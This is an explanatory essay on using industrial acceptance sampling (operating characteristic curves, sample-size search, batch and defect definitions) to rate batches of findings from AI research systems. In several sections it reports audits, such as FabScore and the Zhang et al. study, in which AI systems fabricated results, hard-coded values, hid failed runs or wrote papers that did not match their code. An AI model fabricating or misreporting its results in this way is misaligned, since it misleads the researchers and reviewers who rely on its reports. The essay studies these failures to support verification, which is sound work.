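# Acceptance sampling for batches of AI-generated research findings

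## Lot inspection and the problem of checking AI-generated findings

Acceptance sampling is a way to decide whether to accept a whole batch of goods by inspecting only part of it. An inspector draws some items at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the batch if the count stays within a limit the buyer and producer agreed on beforehand. Engineers at the Bell telephone company developed the method in the 1920s. The US military adopted it for munitions in the Second World War, and makers of drugs, medical devices and food still use it.

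The same arithmetic works for items that aren't physical objects. AI systems now do research with little human help and produce more empirical claims than anyone can test one by one. Someone could draw a few of those claims at random, test each again with fresh data, and count the failures. The conclusions that count would justify are less clear than they are for telephone parts. It might support a rating of the system, meaning an estimate of how often the system is wrong. A person who wants to rely on one particular claim needs something more specific, which the rating may or may not provide.

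### From telephone parts to ISO 2859

Western Electric made the equipment for AT&T's telephone network, in quantities too large to inspect every piece economically. Harold Dodge wanted to know how many pieces an inspector had to check. By 1927 he and his colleague Harry Romig had tables that answered the question, according to a textbook history, *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*. Dodge and Romig (1929) then set out the reasoning in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*. They treated the question as an economic one and looked for the least inspection that would still give the buyer a definite level of protection.

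In their example, a producer delivers pieces in batches of 1,000 (industry calls them "lots"), and normally about 1 percent of the pieces are defective. The buyer considers a batch with 5 percent defective unsatisfactory and tolerates a 10 percent chance of letting such a batch through. For this case the charts give a sample of 130 pieces and an acceptance number of 3, which means the inspector draws 130 pieces at random and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. If four or more are defective, the inspector also checks the other 870. Batches of normal quality seldom fail, so the inspector checks an average of about 164 pieces per batch.

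The buyer's protection does not depend on the producer's record. A batch with 5 percent defective items passes inspection about one time in ten, whoever made it, and a worse batch passes less often. This is a large part of the method's appeal when the buyer cannot see how the producer works. Dodge and Romig used the record only to save money, by picking the plan that needs the least inspection when quality is normal. They also required that the sample be random and that the pieces in a batch come from the same essential conditions of manufacture.

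Bullets are the clearest case for sampling because testing a round uses it up. An army can't test every round and still have some to ship, but if it tests none, it might discover the duds in battle. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, treats bullet testing as the method's original use, although the telephone tables were already more than a decade old when Dodge and Romig finished a set for Army Ordnance in 1942. The Army tables assumed a steady stream of batches from each supplier, and a supplier whose quality slipped moved automatically to tighter inspection.

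The Army and the Navy had separate schemes during the war, and a compromise between them became the military standard MIL-STD-105A in 1950. The last revision, 105E, came out in 1989. The International Organization for Standardization issued its own version, ISO 2859, in 1974, making only minor changes to 105D, the revision then in force. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) note that the core concept and the tables stayed the same throughout. They also report that routine sampling of finished goods has been disappearing from industry for decades and persists especially where regulators impose it.

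### More findings than anyone can check

NIST lists three situations that lead people to sample: testing destroys the item, inspecting every item costs too much, or it takes too long. Retesting a research finding does not destroy it, but the other two conditions already hold for AI output, even for findings that are comparatively easy to check.

Security flaws in software are such findings, because a second person can often trigger the same bug. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and pays outside security firms to reproduce the reported flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) gave the counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) published the November counts on its disclosure dashboard.

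| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside firms had reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Outside firms had confirmed | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Outside firms had not reviewed | 21,119 | 31,590 |

The firms sped up, covering 8 percent of the candidates by May and 17 percent by November, but the unreviewed pile still grew by half. Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step" and has sent 3,225 reports straight to software maintainers without the independent check. Repairs lag further behind. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the project's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 repairs.

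Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, so the 6,376 candidates are not a random sample and the 94.2 percent is not a rating of the whole system. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a very different result with 34 reports from the same project. He rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity, and nine are still open, though one software project is not a random sample either. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the 94.2 percent on another ground, that the ledger contains many duplicates and withdrawn entries. Part of that objection is about definitions, because the glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a true positive as any flaw the firms confirm as real, including duplicates. The curl result is harder to explain that way. Checking severe flaws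 first makes sense for someone who wants dangerous bugs repaired, but it leaves the error rate of the other 31,590 candidates unknown.

No such public count exists for research in general. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, gives one indication of scale, though both the figure and the word "leads" are Anthropic's own. On the checking side, *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how independent evaluators investigated a puzzling energy-efficiency result from the AI Scientist, an automated research system. They spent hours tracing code and logs to reconstruct what the system had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the original research. The paper calls for systems whose claims a reviewer can verify with far less effort than it took to generate them, without rerunning any experiment. This seems right as a requirement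 for record-keeping, but finding out whether an experimental result would replicate still means running an experiment. Acceptance sampling reduces the number of checks while accepting that each one takes a lot of effort.

If an AI system writes its mathematical proofs in a formal language, a program can check every step of every proof, so no one has to sample them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) explains that a passing check certifies the formal artefact, but a person must still judge whether the artefact matches the claim its author made in words. By contrast, no program can certify an empirical claim such as "this drug reduces relapses" by inspecting the sentence, because its truth depends on how patients respond.

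### Peer review, reproduction and replication

Suppose an AI system goes through one hospital's records and reports that patients on drug A relapse less often than patients on drug B. People can check this claim in several ways, but they often use the names for these checks loosely.

Peer review means experts read the manuscript and judge whether the methods and reasoning hold up. Reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original records to check the reported number. Replication means testing the claim with new data, such as a second hospital's records, or with an independent experiment. If drug A looked better at one hospital only because its doctors gave it to healthier patients, reproduction will still succeed, but replication at a hospital with different prescribing habits might expose the error.

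Reproducing findings has become much easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must rerun the analysis to check whether it gets the same results. Models succeeded roughly 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A laboratory could therefore plausibly reproduce every finding in a batch instead of sampling, and it should. This would remove findings whose numbers do not follow from their data, but it would do little to catch code that runs smoothly and implements the wrong algorithm, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) identifies as a major source of error in generated experiments.

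Peer review has a different weakness. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) argues that many methodological faults in AI-generated research may not be visible in the final paper, and that reviewers also need the system's logs and code. An audit of 75 papers in *ScientistOne* (2026) found problems that a polished manuscript can hide, including invented references (up to 21 percent), method sections describing work that never took place, and scores on the wrong scale. Every comparison system in the audit produced papers with failures of this kind. *ScientistOne* proposes building the chain of evidence while the system is making the claim. This resembles manufacturers' move from inspecting finished goods to controlling production, and it probably prevents many defects. But even a complete chain of evidence leads back only to the original data, and the drug A claim could have a flawless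 one.

Only replication tests the claim itself again. A replication can fail when the claim is true or succeed when it is false. Replication is too slow and expensive to do for every finding in a batch, so inspectors have to replicate a sample.

### Who has sampled machine output so far

The closest existing proposal concerns software. Tian Pan's essay *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (tianpan.co, July 2026) discusses coding agents, AI programs that write changes to a code base and submit them for approval. It cites a study of popular open-source projects in which 61 percent of agent-written submissions had no recorded review, and other agents did most of the reviewing that took place. Teams look at whatever seems risky or whatever they happen to see. Pan objects that such a team does not know what share of the output it inspects or how often that output is wrong, and so would not notice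 if the defect rate doubled.

Pan's alternative follows the industrial method closely. Each batch contains one kind of work from one workflow, such as a week's routine updates to software dependencies, because different workflows have different defect rates. The team decides what defect rate it will accept for each kind of output, perhaps 4 percent for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1 percent for wrong decisions about refunds. It then inspects a random sample whose size grows much more slowly than the batch (about 50 items from a batch of 500, but only 125 from one of 3,200). If three of 50 sampled changes are defective, the team fixes those three, has a human review the rest of the batch, and audits what the same workflow has recently delivered.

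Dodge and Romig also prescribed full inspection for a batch that fails, and this step is where research differs most from code. Inspecting every telephone part or code change is laborious but possible. A laboratory that samples because it lacks the resources to replicate 400 findings cannot replicate them all when the sample turns out badly. It needs another way to handle the rejected batch, such as withholding it, publishing it with a warning, or returning it to the system's developers.

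Outside software, Klie and colleagues applied acceptance sampling to the labels that human annotators attach to data, in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024). For scientific findings made by AI, nobody appears to have published a sampling plan as of December 2026. Two projects come near by examining many papers to learn about the system that produced them. *FARS* (2026) presents an automated system that turns research directions into complete papers, and evaluates its output as a whole, rather than a few successes, with 282 expert reviews of 140 papers. The *ScientistOne* audit compares systems by how often their papers fail. But these checks are reviews and audits of evidence. Neither project replicates findings or sets a limit beyond which a batch fails. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that published evaluations mainly measure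 whether a system completes its task and infer scientific value from that. Of the systems it covers, 38 percent report some step for checking novelty, and none reports independent evidence that the step works.

### One finding, one batch, or the system behind them

Pan writes that the sample is for judging the process that produced the batch. According to NIST's handbook, it is for deciding whether the batch is likely to be acceptable, not for estimating the batch's quality. Both describe the same random draw, so it helps to separate its possible purposes.

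Suppose a system reports 400 findings in a month, and a laboratory tries to replicate 40 of them, chosen at random, and two fail. The laboratory now has direct evidence about each of those 40 findings, and it can estimate that about 20 of the full 400 would fail, with a wide margin either way. That estimate might be enough for a journal deciding whether to release the batch, but a scientist who wants to build on one of the 360 unchecked findings has learned only about the batch it came from. An accepted batch can also contain bad items. In Dodge and Romig's example, a batch of 1,000 pieces with ten bad ones nearly always passes, with most of the ten still in it.

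Someone choosing between two AI systems wants to know how good their future findings will be. Traditional acceptance sampling is of limited help because its designers built it only to decide whether to accept or reject a batch. An inspector who finds three defects in a sample of 130 pieces accepts the batch, but the true defect rate could be anywhere from about half a percent to more than 6 percent. Göb and colleagues regard the narrow accept-or-reject purpose as a relic of the Second World War. They think modern quality control also needs inspection to provide information about actual quality and to use what is already known about the producer.

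A good estimate for this month's batch applies to next month's only if the system keeps working the same way on the same sort of question. The international standard has separate parts for a continuing series of batches from an identifiable process (ISO 2859-1) and for isolated batches (ISO 2859-2). Neither part fits well when a developer keeps replacing the model inside an AI research system.

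## Defining the batch, the finding and the defect

Before calculating a figure such as "5 percent of this system's findings are wrong", someone must decide which findings to group together, what counts as one finding, what counts as wrong, and which findings to check. Different choices can change the figure from 5 percent to 100 percent for the same research.

### Which findings belong in one batch

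*Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last revision of the Department of Defense's military standard, calls for a batch to contain, as far as practicable, units of one type, grade, class, size and composition, made under "essentially the same conditions, and at essentially the same time". ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition of ISO 2859-1, requires a buyer with several producers or production processes to apply the standard to each one separately. The calculations behind the standard also need this uniformity. Göb and colleagues explain that these calculations treat the items as the output of a single stable process, in which every item has the same chance of being defective.

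For an AI research system, the conditions of manufacture include at least the model version, the prompts, the available tools, the data sources and the period when the system worked. A batch might be every finding that one system reported in March, using one model version and one set of prompts on the records of one group of hospitals. If the developer changes the model version on 15 March, the findings from that month form two batches.

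Defect rates can vary widely with the choice of model and agent software. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same brief guidelines and had each carry out whole research projects, from the idea to the finished paper. The agents were Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.6), Codex (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Moonshot AI's K2.5). Each agent produced three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, for a total of 117. The researchers compared every paper with its code and output files and found mismatches in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's. The pooled rate is about 38 percent, which is more than seven times Codex's rate and about half of Kimi Code's.

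Suppose a month's output contains 300 findings from an old model version, 2 percent of them false, and 100 from a new version, 20 percent of them false. The batch has 26 false findings in 400, or 6.5 percent. A random sample can estimate that rate, because random sampling works on any finite list, however mixed. But a scientist who relies on the new version's findings would expect, from that rate, about one error in 15 and get one in five. If the new version produces everything next month, the defect rate rises to 20 percent although neither version has changed. And if the batch fails, the laboratory withholds the old version's 294 sound findings along with the rest.

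A separate batch for every prompt would be very uniform, but it would require many more replications in total, because a small batch needs nearly as many as a large one. As a compromise, the Department of Defense allows the inspector to keep recognisable sub-batches together and draw from each at random, in proportion to its size. In the example, this guarantees that a sample of 40 includes ten findings from the new version, although ten are too few to rate that version separately. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Standards for Sampling Plans*, a batch from different shifts and different raw stock may also need a larger sample than a uniform one.

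A sensible working rule is probably to start a new batch whenever the developer changes the model, prompts or tools, and to record each finding's data source and topic so that someone can separate the findings later.

### Claims, papers and runs

The unit is whatever the inspector classes as good or bad. In the military standard it can be a single article, a pair, a length, an area or an operation, and it need not match the unit of purchase. A journal that receives papers can therefore use the individual claim as its unit of inspection.

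In a hypothetical run, an AI system writes ten papers with 20 claims each, and one claim is false. If any false claim makes a paper or a run defective, the defect rate is 0.5 percent by claims, 10 percent by papers and 100 percent by runs. For the paper containing the false claim, taken alone, the rate is 5 percent by claims and 100 percent by papers.

In industrial inspection, a *defect* is a failure to meet one requirement, and a *defective* is a unit with at least one defect. The distinction hardly matters for a finding that makes a single claim, but it matters a lot for a paper, because a paper with one false claim and a paper with 19 each count as one defective. Longer papers also have more chances to contain a false claim. If every claim had an independent 5 percent chance of being false, about 64 percent of 20-claim papers would contain at least one false claim. The real share would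 usually be lower, since claims in the same paper tend to be false together.

The same effect shows up in real data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FabScore*, checked 144 AI-generated papers against their code. Their tool, also called FabScore, has a coding agent extract each numerical result and figure as a separate claim, then read the code for contradictions, and run the code where reading does not settle the matter. The agent gives every claim one of six verdicts:

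- verified, if the code or its output supports the claim
- data fabrication, if the paper describes different data from those the code uses
- experiment fabrication, if the code does not carry out the procedure in the paper
- result fabrication, if the reported number differs from the one the code produces
- no code files, if nothing in the repository relates to the claim
- insufficient evidence, if some code exists but cannot decide the question

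Claims with either of the last two verdicts count as "unverifiable". The tool classed 50.0 percent of 6,978 claims as verified, 28.8 percent as unverifiable and 21.2 percent as fabricated. The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the primary authors and people could help.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Fabricated claims | Unverifiable claims | Papers with any fabrication |
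|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers have a slightly lower defect rate than the AI Scientist papers and a far lower one than the MLR-Agent papers when claims are counted, but a higher rate than both when papers are counted. FARS has the lowest rate on both counts, though its rate by papers is 25 times its rate by claims. None of these rows is a uniform batch. The AI Scientist papers came from four models, the MLR-Agent papers from three, and the conference papers from many separate teams.

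FabScore's way of counting claims has drawbacks for replication. Every table cell is a claim, so one faulty script can produce dozens of fabrications, and a paper with a large table counts for more than a paper with a small one. The accepted conference papers have about 90 claims each, and MLR-Agent's papers have about 18. A system could also halve its defect rate by reporting twice as many claims, if the extra ones had no defects.

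A better unit for a replicated sample is a claim that one replication can settle. "Drug A works better" is too vague. "Among adults who leave hospital after treatment, fewer relapse within a year on drug A than on drug B" is specific enough, and it counts as one finding even if it appears in the abstract, a table and a figure. The laboratory has to write its rule for extracting findings before it draws the sample. It can test the rule by having two people apply it to the same few papers and comparing their lists. A journal that must accept or reject whole papers can still use the paper as its unit, provided nobody compares its rate with one based on claims.

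### Five ways a finding can be bad

A finding can fail in several ways, and different checks expose them.

| Fault | Example with drugs A and B | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The system never ran the analysis and made up the relapse figures | Reading the code and logs |
| Irreproducible | Rerunning the analysis on the same records gives a different figure | Reproduction |
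| False | The figure is correct, but only because doctors gave drug A to healthier patients | Replication |
| Overstated | Drug A helps patients under 50, and the system claims it helps everyone | Replication with older patients |
| Trivial | Drug A does reduce relapses, as the textbooks already say | Expert judgement |

These faults don't always occur together. A system may invent its figures but still be right that drug A works, and then the replication succeeds. A laboratory that counts only failed replications would pass that finding as sound. If it also wants to know how often the system makes things up, it has to audit the logs of each sampled finding and report that count separately.

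Counting trivial findings as defects confuses whether a claim is true with whether anyone cares about it, but if they stay among the sound findings, a system can improve its rating by reporting the obvious. The simplest solution may be to remove them by a fixed rule before drawing the sample and report how many were removed.

The word "fabricated" has no settled meaning. FabScore applies it to any mismatch between the paper and the code or its results, including honest mistakes. Hard-coded or simulated values in place of a real experiment account for 44.6 percent of the experiment fabrications, and wrong formulas or metrics for another 24.0 percent. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5 percent, which its script produced by adding random noise to a fixed 0.85. Most people would call that fabrication, but a wrong formula that the system ran and reported faithfully looks more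 like an error.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a narrower criterion. An answer is fabricated if it states as fact that a computer run was completed when there was none, and honest if it hedges, states an intention or works out the result by hand. A wrong formula would pass if it was faithfully reported. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) uses a broader criterion in one of its tasks, which counts it as fabrication to choose only datasets expected to give high scores, without arguing that they are representative, even if every number is real.

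Definitions like these can change a rating more than the quality of the research does. For *FARS*, the company Analemma gave volunteer reviewers the code and logs and asked them to look for eight kinds of integrity problem, including invented citations and flawed experimental designs. They flagged 39 of the 140 papers they reviewed, or 27.9 percent. FabScore flagged 3 of 30 papers from the same system, or 10.0 percent. With so few papers in FabScore's sample, chance could explain part of the gap, but FabScore also does not cover most of the problems the reviewers were asked to look for. The reviewers' threshold for recording a violation mattered too. They formally recorded one in 16.7 percent of reviews but described at least one of the eight problems in 44.0 percent.

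People do agree fairly well on gross faults. In the environmental science study, two automated annotators agreed on 25 of 26 suspicious answers, and two experts confirmed all ten cases in the study's final count. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), manual checks confirmed 96 percent of the 97 statements that an automated evaluation had labelled as major contradictions. The *FARS* reviewers formally flagged 20 of the 22 reviews that mentioned invented methods or baselines, but only four of the 31 that mentioned faults of language or reasoning. A laboratory should therefore expect most of its disputes to be about overstated findings, and its written definition should cover these in the most detail.

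The definition of a defect must also specify in advance how to count claims that nobody can check. Among the claims in the 27 accepted conference papers, FabScore classed 11.7 percent as fabricated and 68.5 percent as unverifiable. The defect rate is 11.7 percent if unverifiable claims count as acceptable, 37 percent if they are excluded, and 80 percent if they count as defects.

### What the inspector gets to see

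Some defects are not visible in the manuscript, so the definition must specify what evidence the inspector will examine. Zhang and colleagues had all 117 papers scored twice on the ten-point scale used by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, gave the first score from the manuscripts alone. For the second, the three agents each reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, producing 351 reviews.

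| Agent that wrote the papers | Score, manuscript only | Score, with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Claude Code's papers matched the average human submission to ICLR (5.42) when judged on the manuscripts alone, but their lead over Codex's papers almost disappeared when the review included the code. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

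This comparison is imperfect because the reviewers changed along with the evidence, and a stricter reviewer would have given lower scores even without seeing the files. The manuscript-only tool also has trouble telling good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence, because whether a number in a paper matches the output file does not depend on how strict the reviewer is.

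FabScore provides a second test of the same point. It found 1,027 fabricated claims in the conference papers, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of them. The reviewers did worst on experiment fabrication, catching about one in ten. When they did catch a fabrication, it was mostly because the paper contradicted itself.

Six AI researchers checked every fabrication that FabScore reported in 30 randomly chosen papers, with two of them judging each case. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6 percent, so the tool's reports of fabrication are rarely wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how many fabrications it misses.

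The researchers ran the tool on Claude Code but also tried it with Codex on the same 30 papers. Codex reported 337 fabrications, of which the experts confirmed 270. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications that the experts confirmed. Those misses would make the 21.2 percent overall rate more likely too low than too high.

### Critical, major and minor defects

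An error in the third decimal place and a false claim that a drug is safe should not count equally. The military standard sorts defects by their consequences for the user:

- A critical defect would probably make the product hazardous to people who use or depend on it, or stop a major item such as a ship or an aircraft from doing its job.
- A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product materially less usable for its purpose.
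- A minor defect has little effect on use, or departs from a standard in a way that hardly matters.

Each class of defect can have its own acceptable rate, and the Department of Agriculture advises stricter limits for major defects than for minor ones. Under the military rules, inspection also tightens or relaxes separately for each class. A batch can therefore fail because of one serious defect when it would have passed with several minor ones.

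In research, a false claim about a safe dose would be a critical defect, a false main result would be major, and a misreported sample size that changes no conclusion would be minor. Fabrication fits this scheme badly because an invented figure in a footnote may harm no one, which makes it minor, yet it suggests that the system will invent figures elsewhere. There is a good case for treating every proven fabrication as at least major.

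The class of a defect also depends on how the finding will be used, since the same false finding might be harmless in a blog post and dangerous in a treatment guideline. Whoever sets the classes has to assume a use and should write it down before the sample is drawn. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a defect minor when it could get the batch rejected.

### Drawing the sample

The last choice is which findings to check. The military standard requires inspectors to select units at random "without regard to their quality". The Department of Agriculture defines a random sample as one in which each unit has an equal chance of selection, and warns that haphazard picking is generally not good enough. People who try to pick "at random" favour items that are interesting, familiar or near the top of the pile.

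A random sample must be drawn from a complete list, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The laboratory closes the batch, numbers every finding, and stores the list with the code and logs before it generates the random numbers. Otherwise, developers who knew which 40 of 400 findings an inspector would check could rerun those 40 with extra care, or someone could remove an embarrassing finding from the list after the draw. The military standard lets inspectors draw units while a batch is still growing, but they must fix its size first.

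The easiest way to spoil the list is to discard runs. Suppose a system reports 400 findings, 40 of them false, and its developers delete 25 doubtful ones before handing over the list. If all 25 were false, the inspector receives 375 findings with 15 false ones, a defect rate of 4 percent. That rate is fair if users also receive only the filtered findings, but if they receive all 400, the true rate is 10 percent. A system can also discard runs itself, for example by trying an analysis in twenty ways and reporting the one that worked. That finding still belongs on the list, and replication may well show that it is false, but the failed attempts should stay in the stored record. In *FARS*, 22.7 percent of reviews mentioned flawed experimental designs, a category that includes hiding unfavourable runs.

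People who pick "representative" examples introduce a similar bias, though with better intentions. Analemma published all 166 papers from its system's first public run, including weak ones, so a random sample could be drawn from the complete list. But the reviewers chose papers according to their expertise and interests, and 26 papers got no review. The share of papers flagged for integrity problems in the whole run would be 23 percent if none of those 26 had such problems and 39 percent if all of them did. Analemma also posted a small selection of the papers to a public preprint server after people had checked them for accuracy and valid citations, so a sample from there would measure the combined work of the system and its human editors.

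FabScore's headline figure, that over 70 percent of the conference submissions contained fabrications, has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues took all 27 accepted papers with available code and added 27 rejected ones, so the figure describes an even mix of the two. Rejected papers had more fabrications, so the rate among all submissions would be higher if the conference rejected more papers than it accepted.

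The hardest bias to avoid is the preference for findings that are easy to check. Some findings need a year of follow-up or a large computing cluster, and an inspector who draws one of these will want to swap it for an easier one. The 117 papers covered 13 fields, of which five needed only ordinary processors and eight needed graphics processors, which cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues judged that 40 percent of the papers in the less expensive fields had too little experimental evidence, for example a single small dataset, compared with 56 percent in the more expensive ones. An inspector who checked only the less expensive fields would have reported 40 percent, when the figure for the whole collection was 50 percent.

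If a laboratory knows beforehand that it cannot replicate a certain kind of finding, it can leave that kind out of the batch and limit the rating to the kinds that remain. If it discovers the problem after drawing the sample, it should keep the finding in the sample and record it as unresolved. Suppose that in a sample of 40 findings, four fail and six prove too expensive to replicate. Dropping the six gives a failure rate of 12 percent. Keeping them gives a rate between 10 percent, if all six would have passed, and 25 percent, if all six would have failed.

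## Choosing the sample size and the acceptance number

Once a laboratory has closed its list and defined a defect, it must choose how many findings to replicate (n) and how many defects to tolerate among them (c). The standard calculations assume that every sound finding passes its replication and every defective one fails. This assumption is unrealistic for research, but it makes the calculations easier to follow.

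### The probability that a batch passes

Suppose a batch contains N findings, D of them defects. The probability that it passes is the sum of the probabilities of drawing exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c defects in a random sample of n:

P(accept) = sum, for d from 0 to c, of C(D, d) × C(N − D, n − d) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the number of possible samples with exactly d defects, divided by the total number of possible samples. These terms come from the hypergeometric distribution.

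If the batch is much larger than the sample, removing one finding hardly changes what is left, and every draw has nearly the same chance p of being a defect. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* therefore uses the simpler binomial distribution:

P(accept) = sum, for d from 0 to c, of C(n, d) × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

Take a plan that replicates 60 findings and accepts the batch if at most five are defects. The binomial formula gives these probabilities:

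| True defect rate | Probability that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 8% | 65% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 12% | 26% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 1% |

The graph of these values is the plan's operating characteristic curve. A perfect plan would pass every batch up to some limit and fail every batch above it, so its curve would drop vertically at that limit, but this is only possible if the whole batch is checked. When only a sample is checked, the curve slopes, and the laboratory has to decide where it should be high and where it should be low.

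The usual way to choose the two numbers is to fix two points on the curve. Suppose a laboratory will tolerate a defect rate of 5 percent (the acceptable rate) and wants to reject batches with a rate of 15 percent (the rejectable rate). The producer's risk is the probability that a batch with 5 percent defects fails, and the consumer's risk is the probability that a batch with 15 percent defects passes. If the laboratory limits each risk to 10 percent, a plan with 60 replications and an acceptance number of five meets both limits, with a producer's risk of 7.9 percent and a consumer's risk of 9.7 percent.

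The laboratory has promised nothing about the defect rates in between. A batch with 10 percent defects passes a little less than half the time, so the result depends mostly on which findings happen to be sampled.

### Searching for the smallest plan

No formula turns two rates and two risks directly into n and c, so a computer has to search. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie and colleagues describe a standard procedure:

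1. Start with an acceptance number of zero.
2. Find the largest sample that still keeps the producer's risk within its limit. A larger sample would contain too many defects even when the batch is acceptable.
3. Find the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. A smaller one would miss too many bad batches.
4. If the smallest sample from step 3 is no larger than the largest from step 2, use it. Otherwise, raise the acceptance number by one and repeat.

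For the 5 and 15 percent thresholds, with both risks at 10 percent, the search runs as follows:

| Acceptance number | Largest sample the producer's risk allows | Smallest sample the consumer's risk allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 22 | 34 |
| 3 | 35 | 43 |
| 4 | 49 | 52 |
| 5 | 63 | 60 |

With an acceptance number of four, the laboratory would need at least 52 replications to reject enough bad batches, but with more than 49 it would reject too many good ones, so no sample size meets both limits. With an acceptance number of five, any sample size from 60 to 63 meets both, and 60 takes the least work.

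For rough planning, Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, offers a shortcut by listing the required product of the sample size and the rejectable rate for each acceptance number, at a consumer's risk of 10 percent. For an acceptance number of five the product is 9.28, and dividing it by the rejectable rate of 0.15 gives a sample size of about 62, close to the exact answer. The shortcut also shows that lower error rates take more replications to verify. To tell 1 percent from 3 percent with the same risks, a laboratory would need about 310 replications instead of 60, although the ratio between the two rates is still three to one.

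Moving the two thresholds closer together requires even more checks. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a software tutorial, gives an example with a batch of 500, a producer's risk of 5 percent and a consumer's risk of 20 percent. With thresholds of 5 and 15 percent, the sample is 51. Lowering the rejectable rate from 15 to 8 percent increases the sample to 226, nearly half the batch.

Choosing the thresholds and risks is harder, and many users copy the conventional 5 or 10 percent. Hald thought choosing a plan from two fixed risks should be a last resort, because the risks ought to depend on the size of the batch and on how much harm mistakes do. He describes a break-even rate, which in the simplest case is the loss from rejecting one item divided by the loss from accepting one defective item. If publishing a false finding does ten times as much harm as withholding a finding, the break-even rate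 is 10 percent. The 60-replication plan fits that case fairly well, since it passes half of all batches at a defect rate of about 9.4 percent. For findings about drug doses, the ratio might be a hundred to one, which would make the same plan far too lenient.

### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

People often expect a batch ten times as large to need a sample ten times as large. The search with the exact hypergeometric formula gives a different answer for the running example:

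| Findings in the batch | Smallest sample | Acceptance number |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 4 |
| 400 | 50 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 5 |
| Any larger number | 60 | 5 |

The jump from 50 to 59 occurs because the acceptance number must be a whole number. How precisely a laboratory can estimate the defect rate depends mainly on the number of findings in the sample. The batch size matters only because the laboratory draws findings without replacement. When it draws 60 findings from a batch of 1,000, the defect count is about 3 percent less variable than it would be with an infinite batch.

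Batch size has a larger effect on the number of checks when the sample takes up much of the batch. With acceptable and rejectable rates of 1 and 3 percent, a producer's risk of 1 percent and a consumer's risk of 10 percent, Klie and colleagues need 428 checks for a batch of 1,000, 585 for one of 3,380 and 682 for one of 24,799. The third batch is more than seven times as large as the second but needs only 17 percent more checks.

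A rule such as "check 10 percent of every batch" passes bad small batches too easily and rejects good large ones. Suppose the laboratory follows this rule and accepts a batch only if the sample contains no defects. In a batch of 100 findings it checks ten, and a batch with 15 defects passes 18 percent of the time. In a batch of 1,000 it checks 100, and a batch with only ten defects fails about 65 percent of the time.

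Larger batches need fewer replications per finding. A laboratory that can run 60 replications can judge a batch of 400 findings or 40,000, provided they were all produced under the same conditions. But a wrong decision about 40,000 findings does a hundred times as much damage as one about 400, which is a good reason to follow Hald and accept less risk for a large batch.

### Plans that allow no defects

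The simplest rule is to accept a batch only if every sampled finding replicates. If 5 percent of findings are defects, the probability that 59 random findings are all sound is 0.95 to the 59th power, or 4.8 percent. So 59 clean results rule out a defect rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. For other low rates, the required number of clean results is roughly three divided by the rate, which is about 300 to rule out 1 percent and 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent.

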